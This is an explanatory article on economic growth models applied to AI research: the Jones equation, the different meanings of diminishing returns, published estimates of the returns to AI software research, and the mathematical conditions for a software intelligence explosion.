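# Diminishing returns, saturation and changing parameters in growth models of AI research

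## How do economists model research, and how has the model been applied to AI?

Ideas-based growth models are equations that describe how fast technology improves as researchers build on earlier discoveries. Economists developed them to explain why incomes in rich countries have grown at a fairly steady rate for well over a century. In recent years, forecasters have used them to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Depending on the equations' parameters, progress either slows down after AI takes over the research or keeps speeding up. The second outcome is called a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed.

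The model has few parameters, and forecasters usually treat them as constants. People disagree about whether constants describe AI research well, and the debate is hard to follow without seeing the equation.

### The Jones equation

Several recent models of AI takeoff start from the work of the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified an earlier model by Paul Romer. The central equation is

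dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In Jones's setting it is the productivity of an economy. In the AI version it is the software level: how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing hardware yields, given current algorithms, data and training methods. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort at a given moment, which in the original model means roughly the number of researchers.
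- δ is a constant that converts effort into progress. It sets the overall pace and has no bearing on whether progress speeds up or slows down.
- λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because people who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β is idea difficulty, the strength with which each improvement makes the next proportional improvement harder to find.

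Dividing both sides by A makes the role of β clearer. The left-hand side becomes the growth rate, the percentage by which technology improves per year, and the right-hand side becomes δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.25, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by about 16%.

Past discoveries can make researchers more productive even when β is positive. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that economists often write the exponent on A as φ, which equals 1−β. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive and past discoveries help, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate up. When β exceeds 1, even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder.

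### Why Jones added diminishing returns

In Romer's 1990 model, β is zero and λ is one, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. The reasoning starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea. Somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for a million people to use it, whereas a million workers who need computers need a million computers. More researchers therefore mean more ideas for everybody.

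In the model with β at zero, a country that permanently doubles its number of researchers should permanently double its growth rate. Jones argued that this "scale effect" contradicts the record of the industrialised economies, where the number of researchers had risen sharply and growth had not. A β above zero removes the contradiction, because growth can then stay level while research effort rises, with the extra effort offsetting the extra difficulty.

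The change has a price. For the growth rate to hold steady, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

In this model, technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers keeps growing. In the long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, so the growth of technology depends on population growth. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

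The ratio λ/β also matters a great deal for AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call it the returns to research effort, r, in *Estimating Idea Production*. When research effort grows exponentially, r is also the number of times a field's technology doubles each time its cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done in a field doubles its technology twice.

Several economists objected in the late 1990s that evidence from national totals might be misleading. As an economy grows, it spreads its researchers over more products, so the number of researchers per product could be flat, and research on any one product could be as productive as ever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, using data on individual industries, products and firms. Nearly everywhere they looked, research effort was rising steeply while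 research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, was falling steeply.

Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up that pace, around 35% growth a year, for decades. By the end of the period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In the working paper that preceded the published article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

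Those figures give a rough estimate of β. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled every two years, or about twenty times from 1971 to 2010. The growth rate stayed level, so about four doublings of effort offset the difficulty added by twenty doublings of density. Taking λ as 1, β is therefore about 4/20, or 0.2. Jones gives the same figure, and about 3 for the US economy as a whole.

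Research productivity can fall while technology improves rapidly. Chips improved by a factor of about a million over a period in which, by this measure, ideas were getting harder to find every year. Bloom and colleagues concede in the working paper that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They show that a constant percentage improvement takes more and more effort. Whether people or machines will supply that effort is a separate question.

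### What changes when AI does the research

Jones's model takes the supply of researchers as given. Better technology makes people richer but does not produce more scientists. AI that can do a researcher's job would remove that restriction, because better technology would then add to the research workforce directly.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model a whole economy in which output pays for AI workers and research. Both raise output, which then pays for more of each. They take r to be about 0.32 for US productivity, a low value that reflects steeply diminishing returns. Even so, growth in their model accelerates as long as a 1% increase in the stock of machines (AI workers included) raises output by more than 0.68%. They argue that the original model's slow and steady growth depends on investment being unable to multiply labour.

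The software version of the argument leaves out factories, chip production and the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces it with a toy example. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and every two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware runs two AI researchers.

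If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18) while the workforce only doubles, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5), ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers required. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5, and about 1.1, and an endless series of them would take 8 months in total. The dividing line is a doubling of the papers required, which matches the growth of the workforce.

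The toy example leaves out duplication and all research inputs other than labour. Adding them takes a few lines of algebra.

Labour comes first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the total amount of AI labour as

L = C · A

where C is the amount of computing power devoted to the work and A is the efficiency with which software turns computing power into labour. If C stays fixed, labour is proportional to A: software that is twice as good provides twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. (Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same move decades ago, in models where AI labour speeds up Moore's Law.)

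Research effort comes next. AI researchers don't only think. They run experiments, which take computing power, and Erdil and colleagues warn that an analyst who counts only researchers can miss the contribution of experimental compute to software progress. The usual remedy is to let effort depend on both:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

The exponent α, the labour weight, is the percentage by which research effort rises when cognitive labour (L) rises by 1% and computing power (C) stays fixed. Ord's equation is the case α = 1, where labour is the only input. If C is fixed and L is proportional to A, research effort is proportional to A^α.

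Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+αλ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(αλ−β)

The exponent determines whether growth accelerates. If αλ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If αλ equals β, growth is exponential. If αλ is less than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Equivalently, labour-only returns, αλ/β, must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

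Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling of software takes 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the last. Forethought's toy example is the special case in which α and λ are both 1. With each doubling, the workforce doubles and the number of papers needed for the next doubling rises by a factor of 2^β, which is 3 in the fizzle and 1.5 in the explosion. Each doubling therefore takes 1.5 times as long as the last in the fizzle and 0.75 times as long in the explosion.

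In these equations, A measures efficiency, so the model describes a growing quantity of AI labour of a given quality. Ord suggests calling the resulting acceleration an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Forethought includes capability improvements by convention, counting one as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

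### A worked example

This example uses values from a 2025 forecast by Davidson and Houlden: α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25, and 0.375 months (about 11 days) for the first doubling of software after full automation.

The product αλ is 0.3, which is greater than 0.25, so progress accelerates, but only just. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, times as long as the one before. The second doubling is only about nine hours shorter than the first. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor they form a geometric series, and the series has a finite sum:

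0.375 / (1 − 0.966) ≈ 11 months

| Software relative to the start | Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.4 days |
| about a thousand | 10 | 3.2 | 8.1 days |
| about a million | 20 | 5.5 | 5.7 days |
| about a trillion | 40 | 8.3 | 2.9 days |
| about 10^30 | 100 | 10.7 | 9 hours |
| infinite | infinitely many | 11.0 | zero |

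Software becomes infinite at 11 months. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and growth that reaches one is called singular growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. The claim behind such models is that the curve could fit a large part of the real trajectory before something outside the model takes over. That is a reasonable way to use a model, but it leaves open where the good fit ends, which makes an enormous difference in this example. Software reaches a million times its starting level halfway through the 11 months, and the lower rows of the table all extrapolate beyond that level.

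The example's outcome is also sensitive to small changes in its parameters, because αλ exceeds β by only 0.05. If β is lowered from 0.25 to 0.20, the singularity arrives after 5.6 months instead of 11. At 0.30 there is no singularity, and growth is exponential with a doubling every 11 days. At 0.35 each doubling takes about 3.5% longer than the last, and a millionfold improvement takes 10.6 months, compared with 5.5 months when β is 0.25. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4, with β back at 0.25, also turns acceleration into deceleration.

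Authors use the letter r for different quantities. For Erdil and colleagues it is λ/β, which is 2.4 in this example. Forethought's definition, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, is equivalent. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which in his labour-only version is 1+λ−β, or 1.35 with these values of λ and β. With labour as the only input, both definitions put the border between slowing down and speeding up at 1, but a value of 1.35 does not mean the same thing under each. Once compute counts as an input, λ/β above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration, and labour-only returns (1.2 in the example) are the figure to check. Here, r means λ/β unless otherwise noted. Other symbols also vary between papers. The φ of Erdil and Besiroglu is Jones's β, not his 1−β, and the α of Bloom and colleagues is research productivity, not the labour weight.

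### Four things called "diminishing returns"

Arguments about AI takeoff often depend on "diminishing returns", a phrase people use for at least four different things. These enter the model in different places and have different remedies, and one of them isn't in the Jones equation.

Idea difficulty, β, measures how much more effort each proportional improvement takes as discoveries accumulate, however the work is organised. With the example's values of λ and β, research effort has to rise by about a third with every doubling of software, early or late, to keep the growth rate constant.

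The parameter λ captures duplication among researchers working at the same time. With λ at 0.6, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 16 times as fast. The loss from duplication would shrink if the same researchers worked one after another and learned from each other's results, but idea difficulty would remain.

A fixed complementary input is a resource that research needs but that doesn't grow along with labour. In the software model this is computing power, and it enters through α. With α at 0.5, quadrupling AI labour on the same hardware only doubles research effort. More hardware would remedy this but wouldn't change β. Economists have long discussed this concern as Baumol's cost disease. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a 2019 chapter on AI and growth that Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Ben Jones. One of its themes is that the limit on growth may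 be "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The formula R = L^α · C^(1−α) is a mild version of this idea, since extra labour always adds something. If AI labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, research effort stops growing once all the available compute is in use.

Saturation is the approach of a quantity to an upper limit, so that further effort adds less and finally nothing. The textbook form is the logistic equation, which Ord uses to illustrate the point:

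dA/dt = kA · (1 − A/K)

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the upper limit. The growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when A is a tenth of K, by half when A is half of K, and by almost all of its initial value when A is 99% of K. For AI, K is the software ceiling, the highest software level attainable on a given amount of hardware.

Saturation differs in kind from the other three. When ideas get harder to find, the next doubling takes more effort, but enough effort can always achieve it, whereas no amount of effort can push software past a ceiling. The Jones equation has no ceiling term K, and raising β cannot replace it, because a larger β slows progress at every level, while a ceiling has little effect until software comes near it. A forecaster could therefore estimate β well from the history of AI software and still learn almost nothing about K. Ord notes that far below the limit,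 the extra term is tiny and the curve looks like an ordinary exponential.

### What the constant-parameter model assumes

The worked example assumed that α, λ and β each stay constant from the day of full automation to the singularity. Any one of these three assumptions could be wrong even if the other two are right.

The model holds its parameters constant, so the β that applies to the first doubling of software also applies after a millionfold improvement. Forethought expects physical limits to reduce r eventually, but considers it unclear whether they would do so before tremendous progress had taken place. In the worked example, a very small reduction in r would be enough to end the acceleration. If β rose gradually from 0.25 to 0.30 over the first twenty doublings, the acceleration would end before software had improved much more than a millionfold.

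The model assumes that its parameters stay constant over time, so research works the same way at every software level. Forecasters can estimate those parameters from the historical record, in which growing numbers of human researchers used growing amounts of computing power. The model applies the estimates to AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips, and it starts at full automation, with no period in which AI takes over the work task by task. If the labour weight is different under those conditions, even an accurate historical estimate would give the wrong forecast.

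A forecaster who is unsure of the parameters' values can draw each one separately from its own range, provided the parameters are independent. But if scarce computing power lowered α and also lowered λ, by making AI researchers queue for the same experiments, the two would tend to be low together. Since acceleration depends on their product, separate draws would too often pair a low value of one with a high value of the other, and would understate the chance that αλ falls far below β.

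## How are the returns to AI research estimated, and have they stayed constant?

Nobody can observe λ, β or their ratio r directly, so forecasters infer r by comparing how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method divides the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort. In the Jones equation, when both grow at steady rates, software grows λ/β times as fast as effort, so the quotient is r. For example, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so efficiency doubled about 13.3 times. Erdil and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, divided that growth by the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject and got 1.45. This implies that the number of people publishing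 doubled about 9.2 times, a nearly 600-fold increase.

The division only works if both rates are steady. Suppose the number of researchers never changes. They keep finding things and software keeps improving, but research effort has a growth rate of zero, so the quotient is infinite whatever the true value of r. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation and differentiating gives the general rule:

proportional change per year in A's growth rate = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A)

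If the right-hand side is zero, the quotient equals λ/β. If the right-hand side is negative, software is growing faster than the growth in effort can sustain, and the quotient is too high. If the right-hand side is positive, the quotient is too low.

Computer chess shows how large the error from simply dividing growth rates can be. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers run large numbers of tests to decide which changes to keep. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the research input. To measure output, they converted Stockfish's rating gains into software efficiency, using the project's own figures for how many rating points extra computing speed is worth. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first by the second puts r at 2.4, well above 1. When they fitted the whole equation to about 255 dated measurements, they got a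 β of 0.48, a λ of 0.39 and an r of 0.83, which is below 1. Those parameters imply that Stockfish was improving much faster than the growth in testing could sustain, and that its growth rate should have been shrinking by roughly 15% a year.

Fitting the whole equation requires a detailed record in which input and output don't simply rise together. If both grow smoothly, every pair of λ and β with the same ratio fits equally well. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with US data, where the correlation between the number of researchers and productivity was 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data carried about as much information about λ and β separately as three years would have. At the usual significance level, they couldn't even reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

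Steady growth justifies estimating a ratio by division, but the division doesn't give the separate parameters. This is a problem for forecasters because the pace of progress after full automation depends on the difference β−αλ, which they can't calculate from the ratio alone.

### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues had a detailed record only for chess software. For four other kinds of software, they had a single average rate of improvement each, covering between four and 21 years. One number can't determine three unknown parameters, so they used Bayesian inference, starting with very broad assumptions about each parameter and using the observed rate to narrow them. They initially gave r a 90% probability of being between 0.03 and 37. For image recognition, the observed rate narrowed that range to between 0.8 and 2.4.

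*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents some of these results alongside later estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who repeated the estimate for image recognition and added language models, using the number of published papers as the input.

| Software | Source | What counts as research input | Method | r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Tests run per day | Fit to about 255 measurements | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
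| Image recognition | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
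| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The ranges cover 90% of the probability, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval from the published standard error. Six of the seven central values are above 1, but five of the seven ranges include 1. The reinforcement-learning figure concerns how efficiently a system uses training data, while the image-recognition figures concern how efficiently it uses computing power.

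The inputs also differ, since authors are people and chess tests are experiments run on computers. The chess figure is therefore closer to a return on experiments than on researchers. It is also the only estimate in the table based on more than one growth rate, and the only one with a central value below 1. A single chess program can't support much of a conclusion, but the result is a reason for some caution about the other estimates.

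A count of papers in one field also misses ideas that came from elsewhere. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, a technique that vision researchers had developed. Leaving out such research biases the estimate of r if the uncounted research grew at a different rate from the counted research. If it grew more slowly, total effort also grew more slowly than the count, so the true r is higher than the estimate, and if it grew faster, the true r is lower.

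This problem especially affects the image-recognition estimate. It counts only researchers who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning, a combination that was rare in 2012, so the count starts very low and then rises steeply. If the relevant research had grown 100-fold over the decade instead of nearly 600-fold, r would be 2.0 instead of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts can grow far faster than broad ones while a field is young, and they had too little data to tell which count fits best. Newcomers may also be less productive than the people already in the field. If so, effort grew more slowly than the headcount, and r is again higher than estimated.

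Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, adds a rough check from algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year over several decades, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson give this estimate little weight. Their best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

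### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses a median of 1.2 for labour-only returns. They start from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Calculation | Returns afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | | 1.4 |
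| Efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The two upward adjustments broaden what counts as software. Davidson and Houlden measure software in parallel copies of the AI and convert gains in capability into the same unit. They estimate how many doublings in the number of copies are equivalent to doubling training efficiency and using the gain to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2, giving more weight to the experiments. The other adjustment, a factor of 1.45, covers improvements made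 after the initial training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps).

Davidson and Houlden reduce the figure from 4 to 3 to account for fixed computing power. Epoch divides by the growth in researchers alone, and so attributes to them progress that growing computing power helped to produce. Davidson and Houlden keep the reduction modest because they think the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and growing hardware has not let researchers run more experiments of that size. Ho and Whitfill make a much larger reduction in a separate calculation based on laboratory staff and computing budgets.

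The reduction from 3 to 1.7 adjusts for larger hardware. Each new generation of larger machines may have given researchers new algorithms that were easy to find but only work at that size. To estimate this effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two studies of image recognition. OpenAI held performance fixed and found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch fitted a statistical model across many levels of performance and found that it doubled every nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole gap to new hardware and multiply 3 by 9/16. But hardware may explain only part of the gap, because OpenAI's data cover 2012 to 2019 while Epoch's run to 2022, and the methods differ in other ways.

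The final reduction accounts for a forecast decline in returns over time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling, and that returns fall by an equal amount with each order of magnitude of progress, reaching zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.7, that is a fall of 0.17 per order of magnitude. They allow for three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers returns by about 0.5, to 1.2. If full automation came later, returns at that point would be lower still. At their assumed pace of one order of magnitude every two years, returns would fall to 1 in about 2032.

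The figure of ten doesn't fit well with the rest of their paper. Their median distance to the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude from the day of full automation, and they add three, making 14, for a version of the model that starts with present-day AI. With 14, returns would fall by only 0.12 per order of magnitude and would be about 1.3 in 2030. They also say that the straight-line decline could be badly wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse far from the ceiling or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

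Davidson and Houlden's final figure is close to their starting one only because large adjustments cancel out. The upward adjustments nearly triple the figure, and the downward ones cut it by 70%. A different choice at a single step would change the forecast. If they had taken the 1.7 from the machine-learning experiments at face value, the final figure would have been 1.0, on the border between acceleration and slowdown. Using the 2.5 from the human studies would have given 1.5. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes all of these values.

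All three downward adjustments are judgements that the future will differ from the period that produced the data. Davidson and Houlden don't believe that returns are constant. They estimate, in their own units, that returns were about 4 historically and would be 1.2 at full automation. The 1.2 is a forecast, so it is a mistake to cite it as a measurement of AI research.

### How fast does AI software improve?

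Estimates of r for language models also depend on how fast their software has improved, and published rates of improvement differ widely. The last column of the table below divides each rate by the same growth in research input, 2.4-fold a year. This is close to Tadepalli's figure for annual staff growth at the leading AI companies since late 2022.

| What improved | Doubling time | Improvement per year | Implied returns |
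| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing power to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 7 months | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency, with later improvements included | 6 months | 4-fold | 1.6 |
| Price of running a language model of fixed quality, since late 2021 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 2.7 |
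| Software measured in parallel copies, with capability gains included | 3 months | 16-fold | 3.2 |

These rates differ mostly because they measure different things. The eight-month figure comes from Epoch and leaves out everything developers do to a model after its main training run. Davidson and Houlden shorten it to six months to account for that work, and then to three because they count a more capable model as worth more than a second copy of the old one. The price of running a model also falls for reasons other than software progress, such as cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. Tadepalli's seven-month figure uses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who also started from prices but removed the effect of better hardware. Their data covered only a small set of models over a short period.

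Even a single measure gives an uncertain estimate. Epoch's 95% interval for the eight-month doubling time runs from five to 14 months, which implies returns from 1.9 down to 0.7. Other kinds of AI software have improved at very different rates. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training a system to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days, though over a short period. Among algorithms in general, close to half have seen almost no improvement on large problems.

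The difference between training and running a model matters particularly for a software intelligence explosion. Once AI does the research, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends on how much compute each one needs to run, but most historical estimates concern the compute needed for training. The two are related because, under a common rule for allocating training compute, developers increase model size and the amount of data in equal proportion. When training efficiency quadruples, they can match earlier performance with a model half the size, which takes about half as much compute to run, so running efficiency only doubles.

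Davidson and Houlden think a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts running costs by a factor of two to four. Counting only running costs and not capability gains, they lower Epoch's estimate of 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make finished models cheaper to run, such as storing their numbers less precisely. Tadepalli also focuses on running costs and estimates 1.07. Most of the difference between returns of about 1 and returns of 3 or 4 therefore comes from how much value forecasters place on capability.

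### Have the returns changed?

Among these sources, the best evidence of a shift comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. According to METR's figures, which Tadepalli uses, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. The 95% intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not quite overlap. Growth since 2023 has been about 1.5 times as fast as over the whole period, and it must exceed the pre-2023 rate by more.

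Software progress can speed up without a rise in the returns to research. If r is constant, the rate of software progress rises in proportion to the growth rate of research effort. If the growth of effort had risen from about 1.8-fold to 2.4-fold a year, that alone would account for a 1.5-fold increase in the rate of progress. A change of that size is plausible because staff numbers at the leading laboratories have risen steeply since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI companies also report that their own models now speed up their research, which adds effort that headcounts don't include.

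The time horizon is also an imperfect measure of software. It rises when developers train models with more computing power, even if their methods stay the same. Tadepalli adopts an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that better algorithms account for 46% of its growth, with a range of 31% to 71%. The relationship between the time horizon and the software level also isn't fixed. If each doubling of software began to lengthen the horizon more than before, the horizon would accelerate even if software kept improving at the same pace. Higher returns remain possible, but we can't distinguish them from these other explanations using the METR trend.

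A jump in the growth rate of research effort also distorts estimates of r, because software growth takes years to adjust. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so that r is 2, and effort growth doubles from 40% to 80% a year, compounded continuously. Software growth will eventually rise from 80% to 160%, but on the day after the jump it is still 80%, so dividing software growth by effort growth gives 1. Over the first three years, the average quotient is about 1.3. An analyst using those years would conclude that returns had fallen by a third, although λ and β had not changed. Estimates that rely on laboratory data since 2022 may understate r for this reason.

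A real decline could be just as hard to detect. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition programs improved by four orders of magnitude. If the returns to research (r) had fallen by 0.17 with each order of magnitude, as Davidson and Houlden assume for the coming years, r would have gone from about 1.7 to about 1.1 over the decade. Both values are well inside the range of 0.8 to 2.4 that Epoch estimated by assuming r was constant.

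Comparing returns between two periods takes more data than most of these studies had. The Jones equation has three unknown parameters, so determining them takes growth rates for at least three intervals, and more if the data are noisy, as Erdil and colleagues note. Estimating them separately for two periods would take at least six intervals. In every case except chess and US productivity, their study had a growth rate for only one interval.

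Chess comes closest to such a test. Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the Stockfish record and checked it against the rest, where it did slightly better than a model in which testing had no effect on progress. They were testing whether the input mattered, not whether r had changed. They chose the dividing point so that the first part included 2020, when efficiency jumped after Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. If the jump had fallen in the second part, the comparison would have depended mostly on which model happened to allow more for sudden jumps.

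## Can diminishing returns alone stop progress in these models?

If the lower estimates of the returns to AI research are right, and labour-only returns are below 1 when AI takes over the research, progress in the constant-parameter model slows down. It never stops, though, and software eventually passes every finite level.

### A power law has no stopping point

With research fully automated and compute fixed, the Jones equation becomes

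dA/dt = constant × A^(1+αλ−β)

If β = 0.5 and αλ = 0.3, labour-only returns are 0.6 and the exponent is 0.8. The solution is easiest to find by following A^0.2 instead of A. By the chain rule, A^0.2 changes at a rate of 0.2 × A^(−0.8) × dA/dt, and the A^(−0.8) cancels the A^0.8 in the equation for dA/dt. So A^0.2 rises by the same amount every month, and A grows as the fifth power of time.

If the first doubling takes 11 days, as in the earlier worked example, software is a thousand times better after 7.5 months, a million times better after about three years and a billion times better after 13 years. Each thousandfold improvement takes about four times as long as the one before. More generally, whenever β exceeds αλ, software eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/(β−αλ).

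Software can level off at some height K only if dA/dt falls to zero there, but a power of A is never zero when A is positive. The equation also has no level at which research starts to behave differently. In this example, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 0.87, whether A is 1 or a trillion. Ord attributes the missing plateau to the simple power-law form and notes that more flexible equations easily produce one.

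Progress that never stops can still become too slow to matter. If β were 3, the figure Jones gives for the US economy, and αλ were still 0.3, each doubling would take 6.5 times as long as the last, and the tenth would take about 645,000 years. But a slowdown that steep would be obvious by the second or third doubling, and β is only 0.48 in the one detailed estimate for software, which comes from computer chess.

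Under the power law, growth is exponential when αλ equals β and reaches a singularity in finite time when αλ is even slightly larger, with no intermediate case.

### Replacing the power law with a general function

Ord asks how much of this depends on the choice of a power. He writes the equation as

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that stays positive. If software improves at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which software becomes infinite:

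t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges, growth is singular. If it diverges, software may grow extremely fast but remains finite at every date. For f(A) = A², starting at 1, the integral is 1, so software becomes infinite after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units, so software never becomes infinite.

If dA/dt = A·log(A), with the natural logarithm, software grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time, a case the power law leaves out. Growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate, log(A), rises without limit. If u = log(A), then du/dt is dA/dt divided by A, which equals u. So u grows exponentially, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date. Starting from 10, software reaches 100 after 0.69 units of time, then 10^4, 10^8 and 10^16 at further intervals of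 the same length.

The table shows the results of different choices of f, most of them taken from a longer list in Ord's appendix. The date of infinity, where there is one, is t*.

| f(A) | How A grows over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e^(−A) | log(t) | No |
| A^(−999) | t^0.001 | No |
| A^0.8 (the example above) | t^5 | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A·log(A) | e^(e^t) | No |
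| A·log(A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t*−t) | Yes |

Ord suggests one way AI research could follow A·log(A). If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because they learn a little from one another's work, their combined contribution is proportional to A·log(A). The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and because it avoids an infinity he found hard to believe. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of conditions produces this growth. Even slight duplication of work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would be enough to prevent it.

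Suppose some measure of AI, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. Someone who assumes a power law would take the same rising growth rate as a sign that A is approaching infinity.

### How long does one round of improvement take?

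In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back immediately, so when software gets 1% better, the AI workforce also gets 1% larger. In reality, AI researchers have to find a better training method, and the company has to train a model with it, before the better model can join the research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

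He compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a continuous equation to describe the howl well enough. Steps in AI research can take months or years, and treating them as instantaneous gives a different result.

Write A_n for the software level after n rounds. The equation becomes

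A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes the same time, no choice of f can make software infinite at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A² and a start at 2, the next four values are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is double-exponential, but the continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity after half a unit of time, before the first round has finished.

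Singular growth is possible only if the rounds get shorter. If T_n is the duration of round n, Ord proves that software becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The durations T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains from the rounds add up to infinity.

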